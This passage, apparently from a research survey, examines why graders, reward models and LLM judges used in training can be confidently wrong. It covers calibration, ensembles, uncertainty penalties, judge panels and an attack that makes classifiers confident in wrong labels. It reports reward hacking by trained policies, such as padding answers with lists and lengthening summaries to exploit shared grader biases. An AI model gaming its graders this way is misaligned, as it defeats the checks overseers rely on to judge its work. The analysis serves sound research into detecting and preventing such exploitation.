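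With each detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, ordinary networks also accepted at least 99% of data very far from the training set, while the repaired networks accepted none. On more realistic unfamiliar images, the repaired network accepted 6% when trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 51% for an ordinary network, and 26% when trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 77%. A network with an extra class but without the squares did about as well on these realistic images, so most of that improvement probably came from the 300,000 additional images used to train both networks to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Someone training a grader would need a similar collection of strange outputs before knowing which strange outputs the policy will write.

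### What carries over to language models

The theorem applies only loosely to graders built on language models. Their input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a written proof can't be multiplied by a large constant. They also use layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal vector to a standard size. Rashid and colleagues point out that logits computed after this step stay bounded, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1. They leave language models to future work.

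A bound on the logits may be too loose to help. If the largest possible gap between logits were 12, the grader could be 99.9994% confident, far above any threshold a developer would set. Training determines the logits on outputs like those in the training set, but even with a bound, nothing pulls the gap towards zero on other outputs.

Hendrycks (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that classifiers tend to be less confident, as measured by softmax probability, on misclassified and unfamiliar examples than on correctly classified ones. This tendency is useful for filtering a fixed set of inputs, but it is less reassuring when a policy is rewarded for finding the exceptions.

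### Reward scores as probabilities

For many reward models, it is doubtful whether the score is a probability of correctness even on familiar outputs. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training fits a score r so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry model. Because it uses only the difference between scores, adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt fits the data equally well. A developer who applies σ to a single score gets a number between 0 and 1 that depends on this arbitrary constant.

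If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters prefer A. Applying σ to each score separately gives 88% for A and 73% for B. Adding 3 to both original scores gives 99% and 98%, and subtracting 3 instead gives 27% and 12%. The predicted preference stays at 73% because the difference between the scores doesn't change. If answers needed at least 95% to pass, both would pass with 3 added, and neither would pass with the original scores or with 3 subtracted, even though all three versions of the model predict the same preference for every pair of answers.

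The constant added to a reward model's scores can also differ between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The relation between a response's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt, so a fixed threshold would be stricter on some prompts than on others. GRPO removes such a constant by subtracting the group average, but the constant still affects a gate that uses the raw score.

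Even with the right constant, the score would reflect only how likely raters are to prefer an output. If both proofs in a pair are wrong, raters may still strongly prefer the clearer one, and the reward model learns to score it much higher. The size of the difference can also be misleading. If 70% of raters would prefer A to B, A's score should be 0.85 higher. But when each pair has only one rater's verdict, a network large enough to memorize the verdicts can keep reducing its training loss by increasing the difference.

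The difference between two answers' scores can be a good measure of confidence on familiar data. *WildReward* (2026) applied Platt scaling to these differences, fitting it on half of a benchmark and testing it on the other half, which came from the same distribution. The expected calibration error was below 3%. The model was trained on ordered ratings rather than preference pairs, but it was tested on judging which of two answers was better.

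### When the right score depends on the policy

Process reward models score unfinished solutions, and developers often read the score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this by having language models complete each partial solution many times and counting how many completions were correct. The reward models tended to overestimate the chance of success. The problem was worse on AIME competition problems, which were harder and unlike the training data, than on the more familiar MATH-500. It was also worse when a weaker model wrote the solutions.

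Part of this error comes from changes in the policy rather than from unfamiliar text. A strong model might correctly finish a given half-finished solution 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, but a process reward model that sees only the text must give the same score in both cases. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates this effect from the reward model's own error. Even with the effect removed, its reward model was unreliable on new problems, and more so on geometry problems from outside its training distribution.

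During training, a score that was too optimistic may become more accurate as the policy gets better at finishing solutions, but harder problems and unfamiliar text may make it less accurate. Only the second effect applies to a grader of finished answers, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Recalibration on new data can help. Park and colleagues found temperature scaling inadequate, so they retrained the last layer of the reward model to predict a range of success probabilities. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also reports substantially better calibration, but only for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

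### The verdict tokens of LLM judges

A prompted judge has no separate output for confidence, so developers often use the probability of the word it writes as its verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) defines the usual version:

P(yes) = probability of all "yes" tokens / (probability of all "yes" tokens + probability of all "no" tokens)

If the various spellings of "yes" have a total probability of 0.90 and those of "no" 0.02, the confidence is 0.90/0.92, or 98%.

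The token probability of "yes" is the probability that the judge will write "yes" next, which can be very different from the probability that the answer is correct. The difference can be especially large if the judge writes an analysis first. Once the judge has written that every step holds, the next word is almost certain to be "yes", even if the judge missed an error. Suppose the judge would write a favourable analysis 70% of the time and an unfavourable one 30% of the time. Each verdict could still have a token probability of 99.9%, because the uncertainty was in which analysis the judge would write.

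*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on public benchmarks for checking claims and summaries. When the model gave its verdicts in JSON, a structured data format, between 99.4% and 100% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. A grader set to abstain below 95% confidence would almost never have abstained.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.37 on news summaries, 0.52 on general claims and 0.51 on scientific claims. Three Qwen3.5 judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters had values between 0.32 and 0.49, so they tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for such a judge would tend to increase the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

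Token probabilities sometimes perform better than this. On data from the job site Indeed, where the researchers work, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC was 0.995 for grammar and 0.91 for whether an attribution was present. It was only about 0.71 on two checks of factual accuracy, so a developer would have to test each judge on each task.

Qi and colleagues get better results from the judge's written analysis. Their measures include the share of its intermediate conclusions that agree with the final verdict, since a wrong verdict often contradicts part of the reasoning before it. Their method raised AUROC on the three public benchmarks to 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91. However, a judge that fails to notice an error may still write a consistent analysis.

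Overconfidence is common among LLM judges more generally. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the judges' stated confidence significantly exceeded their accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that a linear probe, a small model that reads the judge's internal activations, gave better-calibrated confidence estimates than asking the judge for its confidence or sampling several judgments. None of these studies tested a judge on outputs from a policy during training.

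### Wrong answers from stronger models

A policy's outputs can mislead a grader by becoming more convincing, even if they don't become strange. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both as generators, which wrote solutions, and as verifiers, which accepted or rejected them without seeing reference answers. The problems included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 testing reasoning in ordinary language.

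Stronger generators tend to fail on harder problems, which could distort a comparison of their errors. The researchers therefore compared how often verifiers rejected wrong answers using only problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers generally rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger generators, in all three subject areas. Verifiers accepted correct answers at a high rate, which rose somewhat with stronger generators.

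Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer. If the weaker generator is right half the time, the previous section's formula gives an error rate of 24% among its accepted answers. The stronger generator would have to be right 72% of the time to match that rate. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct, the weaker generator would have to be right 86% of the time and the stronger one 94%, so filtering the stronger generator's answers with the verifier would raise accuracy by about one percentage point.

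Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kind of mistakes that strong models make. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and missing final answers. These surface errors became less frequent as the generators improved, which supports the explanation, although the evidence relies on another LLM judge to find the errors.

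In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the probability that two people, each picking one of the first six primes at random, get an even sum. The correct answer is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. A stronger model might instead assume that the two people can't pick the same prime, and get 2/3. A verifier would find no contradiction or bad arithmetic in that solution, so to reject it, the verifier would have to detect the unjustified assumption.

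Errors in the answer key could explain some of the decline. If the key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it appears wrong. Including only problems that every generator got wrong at least once would tend to keep such cases. But for this to explain the whole fall from 68% to 17%, about three-quarters of the stronger model's supposed errors would have to be correct answers, which seems unlikely.

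Rejection rates still fell with stronger generators when the verifiers were models trained to reason at length, when the verifier was the much larger Qwen3-235B, and when the prompt told the verifier to solve the problem first. Like Iyengar's comparison, these tests used different generators rather than a single improving policy. The verifiers also gave verdicts without confidence scores, so the tests don't show how many mistaken acceptances a confidence threshold would have caught.

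### When the grader can't solve the problem

In the same experiments, harder problems made verifiers reject more correct answers but had no consistent effect on their ability to reject wrong ones. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the generator's. On one probability problem, GPT-4o rejected the correct answer of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. When verifiers rejected correct answers on hard problems, 39% of their analyses contained a mistake in their own solution.

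A verifier that picks its own answer and accepts only outputs that match it can do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer, and if the generator's wrong answers are evenly split between the two wrong options, it accepts half of them. Every answer it accepts is wrong, yet its confidence need not be lower than usual.

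Being able to solve a problem isn't enough to make a model good at verifying solutions to it. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers also differ in how well they spot subtle errors in reasoning they didn't produce.

### Two failures that need different remedies

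A grader can be confidently wrong because an output is unlike anything it has learned to judge, such as a page of meaningless symbols that happens to score 0.98. It can also be confidently wrong because it can't find an error in an ordinary-looking output. For example, it may not be good enough at mathematics to spot a false lemma in a clear proof.

Out-of-distribution detectors are designed for the first failure. They look for inputs that differ from the training distribution, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) explains. Some measure the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training examples, and others estimate how probable the input is. Neither quantity depends on whether the output being graded is correct. If a false proof and a true one are equally typical of the training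 data, a detector based on typicality gives them the same score.

Suppose a grader confidently accepts 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct, 80 are ordinary-looking errors and 20 are strange errors. A detector flags 95% of strange outputs and 5% of ordinary ones.

| | Before the detector | After the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 855 |
| Ordinary-looking errors | 80 | 76 |
| Strange errors | 20 | 1 |
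| Error rate | 10.0% | 8.2% to 8.3% |

The detector identifies strange outputs almost perfectly, but the error rate barely falls, and 45 correct outputs lose their reward. If the proportions were reversed, with 80 strange errors and 20 ordinary ones, the same detector would cut the error rate from 10% to about 2.6%.

Real detectors are less reliable than this one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of them mistake uncertainty or unusual features for unfamiliarity. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input that is ambiguous, and an input can have unusual features without coming from a different distribution. They find that larger models and more data don't remove the confusion. Estimating the probability of inputs directly has problems too. Salehi and colleagues report that autoregressive models, which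 build up an input one piece at a time, sometimes give abnormal inputs a higher likelihood than normal ones.

To find out which failure they have, developers can collect gold labels for a sample of confidently accepted outputs and compare the detector's scores for the correct and incorrect ones. If the errors have clearly higher unfamiliarity scores, a penalty on unfamiliar outputs could remove many of them. If the scores look the same, the penalty will mostly discourage unusual correct answers, and the developers need a grader that is better at the task. They would have to repeat the comparison during training, since a policy that stops writing strange errors may start writing more convincing ones.

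## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties under optimization

A wrong output sometimes scores highly only because of an accident in one grader's training. An ensemble of graders can reveal this, because the other graders will usually score the output lower. *RewardUQ* (2026), which classifies reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes ensembles as the most common approach.

### Errors that graders share

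*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, compares the variance penalty with worst-case scoring, which uses the lowest score, and with the plain mean. If k graders give an output the scores r₁, r₂, …, r_k, with mean m, the penalized reward is

m − λ × (1/k) × Σ (rᵢ − m)²

Averaging an ensemble's scores is not conservative, because a single grader that badly overrates an output can raise the mean. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score in the ensemble, so it overrates an output only if every grader does.

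The table shows how three graders might score two wrong outputs to the same problem, with λ = 1.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Wrong output B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

If all three graders give a correct solution 0.75, both wrong outputs have higher mean scores. Worst-case scoring and the variance penalty each rank A below the correct solution but still rank B above it. Even with λ at 1,000, B's reward would be 0.88. An abstaining grader that accepts an output only if every member scores it at least 0.9 would abstain on A and accept B.

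A penalty on the variance of an ensemble's scores misses errors that all the graders share, because it depends only on differences between graders. Each grader's score is the true value, plus a shared error b, plus an individual error eᵢ. Subtracting the mean from each score cancels both the true value and b, so the variance does not depend on b. Averaging the scores of five graders with independent individual errors reduces the variance from those errors to a fifth of one grader's, but it leaves all of b in the mean. A policy can therefore collect more reward by moving towards outputs with a large b, and no choice of the penalty's weight λ will prevent this.

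Adding more graders doesn't help with shared errors. If each of five graders independently accepts a wrong output 20% of the time, all five will accept it only about 0.03% of the time. But if 1% of wrong outputs exploit a weakness common to all the graders, an ensemble that requires unanimous acceptance will still accept at least 1% of wrong outputs, however many graders it has. Training then makes the outputs that exploit the weakness more common.

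### Two tests of ensembles

An ensemble helps less when its members share more of the errors that optimization finds. Two groups tested this in 2023 and reached different conclusions.

Coste and colleagues studied overoptimization, in which a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality starts to fall. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, which differed only in the order of that data and in the random starting values of the layer that produces the score. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

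Worst-case scoring and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 outputs per prompt. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

They also trained policies with PPO, which, like GRPO, reinforces high-scoring outputs in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without noticeably worsening the final policy. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

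With noisy labels, the variance among the five ensemble members grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximized their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The penalty mostly kept the policy from moving towards outputs on which the members disagreed.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. These 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data.

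The reward models' differences became apparent when one was used to select summaries. One of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries and gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for unselected summaries. Reward models with the same pretraining gave those choices 2.63, and reward models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. A developer who checked the scores only against models with the same pretraining would find a gap of 0.25, less than half the gap of 0.53 with differently pretrained models.

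Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds also produced better results. According to a larger reward model, the best of 64 summaries beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time when chosen by a single reward model, 87.3% when chosen by an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% when chosen by one whose members differed in pretraining seed.

PPO pushed the policies further. The table shows the quality of a dialogue assistant trained with the smallest reward models, again scored by the larger reward model. A lower KL weight allows more optimization.

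| KL penalty weight | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Different pretraining, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Both kinds of ensemble delayed the decline and made it smaller, but the kind that varied the pretraining helped far more. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave worse results than using the mean alone. In most of the other experiments, the methods of combining scores differed little and the mean was at or near the top, so most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging out individual errors, with little added by penalizing disagreement.

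With larger reward models and different pretraining, the evaluator's scores no longer showed this decline. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Evaluation with a prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not been trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for tricks in the outputs. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Policies trained on the individual members showed the same trends, so the ensemble had no disagreement to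 penalize.

### Why the conclusions differ

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. In both, ensembles beat single reward models, but PPO still overoptimized without enough KL control. Coste reported stronger protection than Eisenstein, but the ensembles themselves probably don't explain the difference, because Coste's reward models all shared their pretraining, which Eisenstein's results suggest is the weaker design.

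A more likely explanation is the standard each study used to judge outputs. In Coste's experiments, the same model supplied the preference labels and judged the final policy. If that model overrated long answers, an ensemble that learned the same bias made no error by that standard. Eisenstein's dialogue and summary labels came from people, who slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries with more copying. The reward models extended those preferences to summaries far longer than any the raters had seen, and the researchers counted this as hacking.

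The label noise in Coste's experiments also favoured ensembles. Random flips don't consistently reward any feature of the text, and the members disagreed more from the start when labels were noisy. A consistent human bias produces the same error in every member, so it adds to b and a variance penalty can't correct it.

Eisenstein's group also trained each policy roughly to convergence at every KL weight. They point out that a policy observed partway through training, as in Coste's study, may not have found the highest reward available at that distance from the initial policy. Neither group changed these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

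### A guarantee and its assumption

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) includes a proof that its uncertainty penalty works for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn only from recorded data. The method trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, then trains the policy inside that model. The policy can exploit the model's mistakes much as a language model exploits a grader's, so *MOPO* subtracts λu(s, a) from the reward for taking action a in state s, where u estimates the model's error.

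Write V(π) for the true long-run reward of a policy π, and U(π) for the total of u along the path that π takes through the model. The policy π̂ that maximizes the penalized reward satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π

So π̂ does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. The argument is easier to follow for a grader that scores finished outputs. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the grader's score, and suppose the two never differ by more than u. Then, writing E_π for an average over the outputs of policy π,

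E_π̂[r] ≥ E_π̂[r̂ − u] ≥ E_π[r̂ − u] ≥ E_π[r − 2u]

The middle inequality holds because π̂ maximizes the penalized score. The outer two use the assumption that u bounds the error, once on the outputs of π̂ and once on those of the comparison policy.

The first inequality is the weak point. Nobody knows which outputs π̂ will write until optimization has finished, so u has to bound the error on every output the optimizer could reach. *MOPO* assumes such a bound for all states and actions. A bound that holds on 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs isn't enough if the optimizer can reach the rest. In Arbital's example, a single bad action with an understated error made a bad choice much more likely.

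A bound that is certain to hold may be too loose to be useful. If any unfamiliar proof could be wrong, a bound u that is safe for all of them is close to 1, so it guarantees almost nothing about policies that write correct but unfamiliar proofs. This is a particular problem for weak graders, because a stronger policy's best work may be what they are least able to evaluate.

In practice, Yu and colleagues based the penalty on the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in an ensemble, and they acknowledge that this estimate comes with no guarantee. *MOPO* still scored higher on average than the same kind of method without a penalty on 11 of 12 standard simulated-robot datasets. In a task where a simulated ant had to run in a direction that the recorded data didn't cover, it scored 2,531, compared with 14 without the penalty. A penalty can therefore help a great deal even if it doesn't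 meet the condition in the proof, but then only experiments can show how far to trust it.

### Ensembles where data are scarce

Disagreement within an ensemble is least likely to reveal errors far from the training data. Fu and Levine (2021), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Normalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, trained 32 neural networks on a few points from a sine curve, each with a different random initialization and a resampled version of the data. Away from the data, most of the networks made similar predictions, so the ensemble was confident even where it was wrong.

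Their alternative, NEMO, asks how easily the network could have learned a different answer. For a grader, this would mean adding the new output to the training data twice, once labelled correct and once labelled wrong, and retraining each time. Let p₁ be the probability of "correct" after the first retraining, and p₀ the probability of "wrong" after the second. The confidence that the output is correct is

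p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

If an output closely resembles many correct training examples, the network will have trouble fitting the label "wrong" to it. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₀ = 0.05, the confidence is 95%. If an output is unlike anything in the data, the network can easily fit either label. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₀ = 0.97, the confidence is 51%, and the grader would abstain. The method would probably still be confident about a false proof that looks to the grader like many true ones, because the true proofs would make the label "wrong" hard to fit.

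Retraining for every possible label takes a lot of compute, so NEMO keeps one network per label and updates them all slightly at each step of the search. On a task of designing superconductors, its best designs scored 127, compared with 90 for a single network and 88 for an ensemble that used the mean with no penalty. On a molecule-design task, however, the three methods' best designs were about equally good, and NEMO's typical design was worse than the ensemble's.

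### Measuring distance from the training data

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid an ensemble altogether. A reward model first turns an output into a list of numbers, its embedding e, then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Their method, AdvPO, treats the embedding as sound and the weights φ as uncertain. It summarizes the training data in a matrix

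M = aI + Σ e eᵀ

where the sum runs over the embeddings of the training outputs, I is the identity matrix and a is a small constant. The uncertainty of a new output is

b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b here is a constant that sets the level of confidence. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, 10,000 training outputs have the embedding (1, 0), four have (0, 1), and a is 1. The uncertainty is then 0.01b for another output at (1, 0) and 0.45b for one at (0, 1). Several copies of a reward model might extrapolate in the same way to (0, 1), but this formula would still give it a high uncertainty, because it measures distance from the data directly.

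AdvPO then considers a "confidence ball" containing every set of weights close enough to the learned weights φ̂:

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

It trains the policy to do well under the least favourable weights in this set. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's outputs minus the average embedding of some acceptable reference answers. The least favourable weights give the policy an average advantage over the references of

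φ̂ᵀg − b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

Zhang's group prove that this is less pessimistic than penalizing each output separately. If half the policy's outputs have the embedding (1, 1) and half have (1, −1), each output has an uncertainty of about 0.45b. The average embedding is (1, 0), which has an uncertainty of 0.01b, because weights that overrate one half of the outputs underrate the other. Using the average makes sense for protecting average reward, but an abstaining grader has to decide about each output individually.

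The proof behind the uncertainty formula assumes an infinitely wide network. It also leaves a constant error term, which AdvPO drops because the term is the same for every output. Dropping it doesn't change how outputs rank by uncertainty, but it would matter for a grader with a fixed confidence threshold, since every output's true error could be larger than the formula implies.

In a test where a 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards, this uncertainty rose along with the gap between the learned and true rewards. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models failed to track that gap on Reddit summaries, and enlarging it to five didn't fix this. When GPT-4 and human reviewers compared summaries, AdvPO's beat ordinary PPO's 75% of the time and lost 18%. Some of that advantage came from the reference answers, since AdvPO won 55% and lost 39% against a version of PPO that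 also used them.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of nearly the same form, which measures distance from the outputs the policy produced before reinforcement learning. Both penalties could catch outputs like Eisenstein's greatly lengthened summaries if the embedding reflects their unusual length. Like other detectors of unfamiliar outputs, they would miss a false proof whose embedding resembles that of a correct one.

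### Newer reward models

The variance penalty did poorly on a more recent policy, Qwen2.5-7B. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, tested it with an ensemble of 20 reward models and a λ of 0.1, taken from Coste's work, using a separate reward model as the source of truth. They measured the probability that training leaves the policy worse than it started. This probability ranged from 28% to 64% with ordinary PPO and from 27% to 62% with the variance penalty, depending on how far they let the policy move.

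Their own method, RAPO, lowered the probability to between 5% and 7%. It subtracts a baseline for the prompt from each output's reward, then divides the result by the variance. Suppose one output scores 2 above the baseline with a variance of 4, and another scores 1 above it with a variance of 0.5. Subtracting a tenth of the variance leaves the more uncertain output ahead, at 1.6 to 0.95, but dividing by the variance puts it behind, at 0.5 to 2.

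Dividing by the variance also weakens the negative signal for below-baseline outputs that the graders disagree about. An output 2 below the baseline with a variance of 4 gets −0.5 instead of −2, so the policy learns little from it. This resembles dropping outputs the graders disagree about from a GRPO group, whereas subtracting a penalty pushes the policy away from them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also scales rewards down, using both the model's uncertainty and the uncertainty in human preferences.

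A larger λ might not have made the subtracted penalty work. In simulated choices among 50 options with exactly correct variances, a λ of 1 raised the chance of ending up worse off from 16% to 29%. Dividing by the variance also does better in theory, but the proof assumes that the scores scatter around the true reward, so it doesn't cover errors that all the graders share. RAPO's success with Qwen therefore suggests that errors specific to individual graders caused much of the harm in that experiment, and it may not carry over to graders with a strong common bias.

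Banerjee and colleagues also found that much of the disagreement among reward models is unrelated to which answer is better. They trained ten reward models that differed only in training randomness, and scored answers to reasoning problems on a scale of 1 to 20. The scores for a preferred answer had an average variance of 4.71, but the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores had an average variance of only 0.09. Most of the variance came from the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined, so a gate on the raw variance could abstain on answers that the models rank almost identically. Eisenstein's group addressed this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

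Other reward models estimate uncertainty without a full ensemble. *RewardUQ* describes a Bayesian approach that puts a probability distribution over a single model's parameters, and distributional reward models, which predict a mean and a variance for each output. The predicted variance reflects noise in the preferences, such as disagreement among raters, so it can be small for a polished but false proof that raters consistently prefer.

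Representing uncertainty doesn't automatically make training cautious. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies an output's starting probability by exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean μ and variance σ², the average of that factor is

exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²))

which is the factor for a certain reward of μ + σ²/(2β). With β at 0.1 and σ at 0.2, the uncertainty adds 0.2 to the effective reward. A developer who averages over the uncertainty in this way gives the policy a bonus for outputs the grader knows little about.

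*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove shared biases instead of detecting them through disagreement. Its model builds each reward from a small number of non-negative factors, which is meant to suppress misleading cues such as length and style. The paper reports that this substantially reduces overoptimization. Shared biases are the right errors to target, but the method depends on the factors separating style from quality when the raters' preferences mix the two.

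Some evidence suggests that an ensemble's uncertainty can be informative about a policy's own outputs. *POETS* (2026) trains several policies together and derives a reward estimate from each. It reports that the resulting ensemble is well calibrated on molecule-design benchmarks, where an oracle supplies the true score. The test correlates the ensemble's variance with its squared error. Even for a perfectly calibrated ensemble with normally distributed errors, that correlation can't exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58, because individual errors vary so much by chance. A good result therefore shows that higher variance tends to go with larger errors, but some large errors could still occur at low variance, and those would get past a confidence threshold.

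### Panels of judges

Developers can also build an ensemble by prompting several LLM judges. Iyengar's tests showed that different judges often accept the same wrong answers, even though the judges might seem more independent than copies of one reward model.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a result by Chen that correlations between pairs of judges aren't enough to determine how often all the judges on a panel fail together. The table shows two possible panels of three judges, each grading 100 wrong outputs.

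| Judges that accept the wrong output | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly two | 30 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the errors in both panels are spread evenly among the judges. Each judge then accepts 20 of the wrong outputs, and each pair accepts 10 of the same ones, so the pairwise correlations are identical. If acceptance has to be unanimous, Panel 1 passes no wrong outputs and Panel 2 passes 10. If a majority is enough, Panel 1 passes 30 and Panel 2 still passes 10. Developers need to test the actual voting rule on outputs with gold labels, and repeat the test as the policy changes.

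### Penalties and abstention

The language-model experiments above use ensembles to change the reward. None trains a policy against an ensemble that can abstain, and none reports what share of the outputs accepted above a fixed confidence threshold are wrong. Their results are mostly average rewards and win rates, which can improve while that share rises.

The design closest to *MOPO* is MOReL, an offline reinforcement learning method that Kidambi and colleagues developed at about the same time. MOReL ends a simulated run when uncertainty passes a hard threshold. *MOPO* argues that a soft penalty has a potential advantage, because the agent can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. That advantage disappears when a grader scores only finished outputs, since the policy can't return from an uncertain output after the grader has scored it.

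A hard threshold based on ensemble agreement would miss the same errors as a penalty. Eisenstein's ensemble members all scored the list-filled answers higher, so an ensemble that abstained only when its members disagreed would probably have kept rewarding those answers.

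## Deliberate search for confident grader errors

Eisenstein's group noticed the list-filled answers only after training, when they read the policies' outputs. Developers would rather find such errors before training, and several groups have built searches for them. These searches differ in how much access to the grader they need and in how closely the outputs they find resemble what a policy would write.

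### Attacks on the confidence estimate

Most attacks on image classifiers change a picture slightly until the classifier mislabels it. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that changes the classifier's confidence but not its labels. The method works out which small change to each pixel would raise the classifier's confidence in its current label. It makes that change if the label is wrong and the opposite change if the label is right. If a change would alter the label, the method halves it and tries again. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, but it can end up more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones.

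The attacker needs the true labels. The stronger version also requires the network's gradients, which show how its output changes with each pixel. In the weaker version, the attacker sees only the network's predicted labels and takes gradients from substitute networks instead.

The stronger attack on EfficientNetB0, a photograph classifier with 77.7% accuracy, changed pixels by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or slightly more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Afterwards, almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong. Averaged over all confidence thresholds, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 6.9% to 55%. The weaker attack raised it to 30%, with a pixel-change limit ten times as large.

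Ensembles helped somewhat. The weaker attack raised the average error rate of a single ResNet50 classifier from 7.0% to 46%, and that of an ensemble of five from 6.4% to 38%.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a classifier trained to abstain. One version accepted 77.8% of images from CIFAR-10, and 0.67% of its accepted predictions were wrong. The attack raised that error rate to 8.29% by making the classifier accept nearly every image it mislabelled. It mislabelled 6.46% of all images before and after the attack, and accepting all of those mistakes would have given an error rate of 8.30%.

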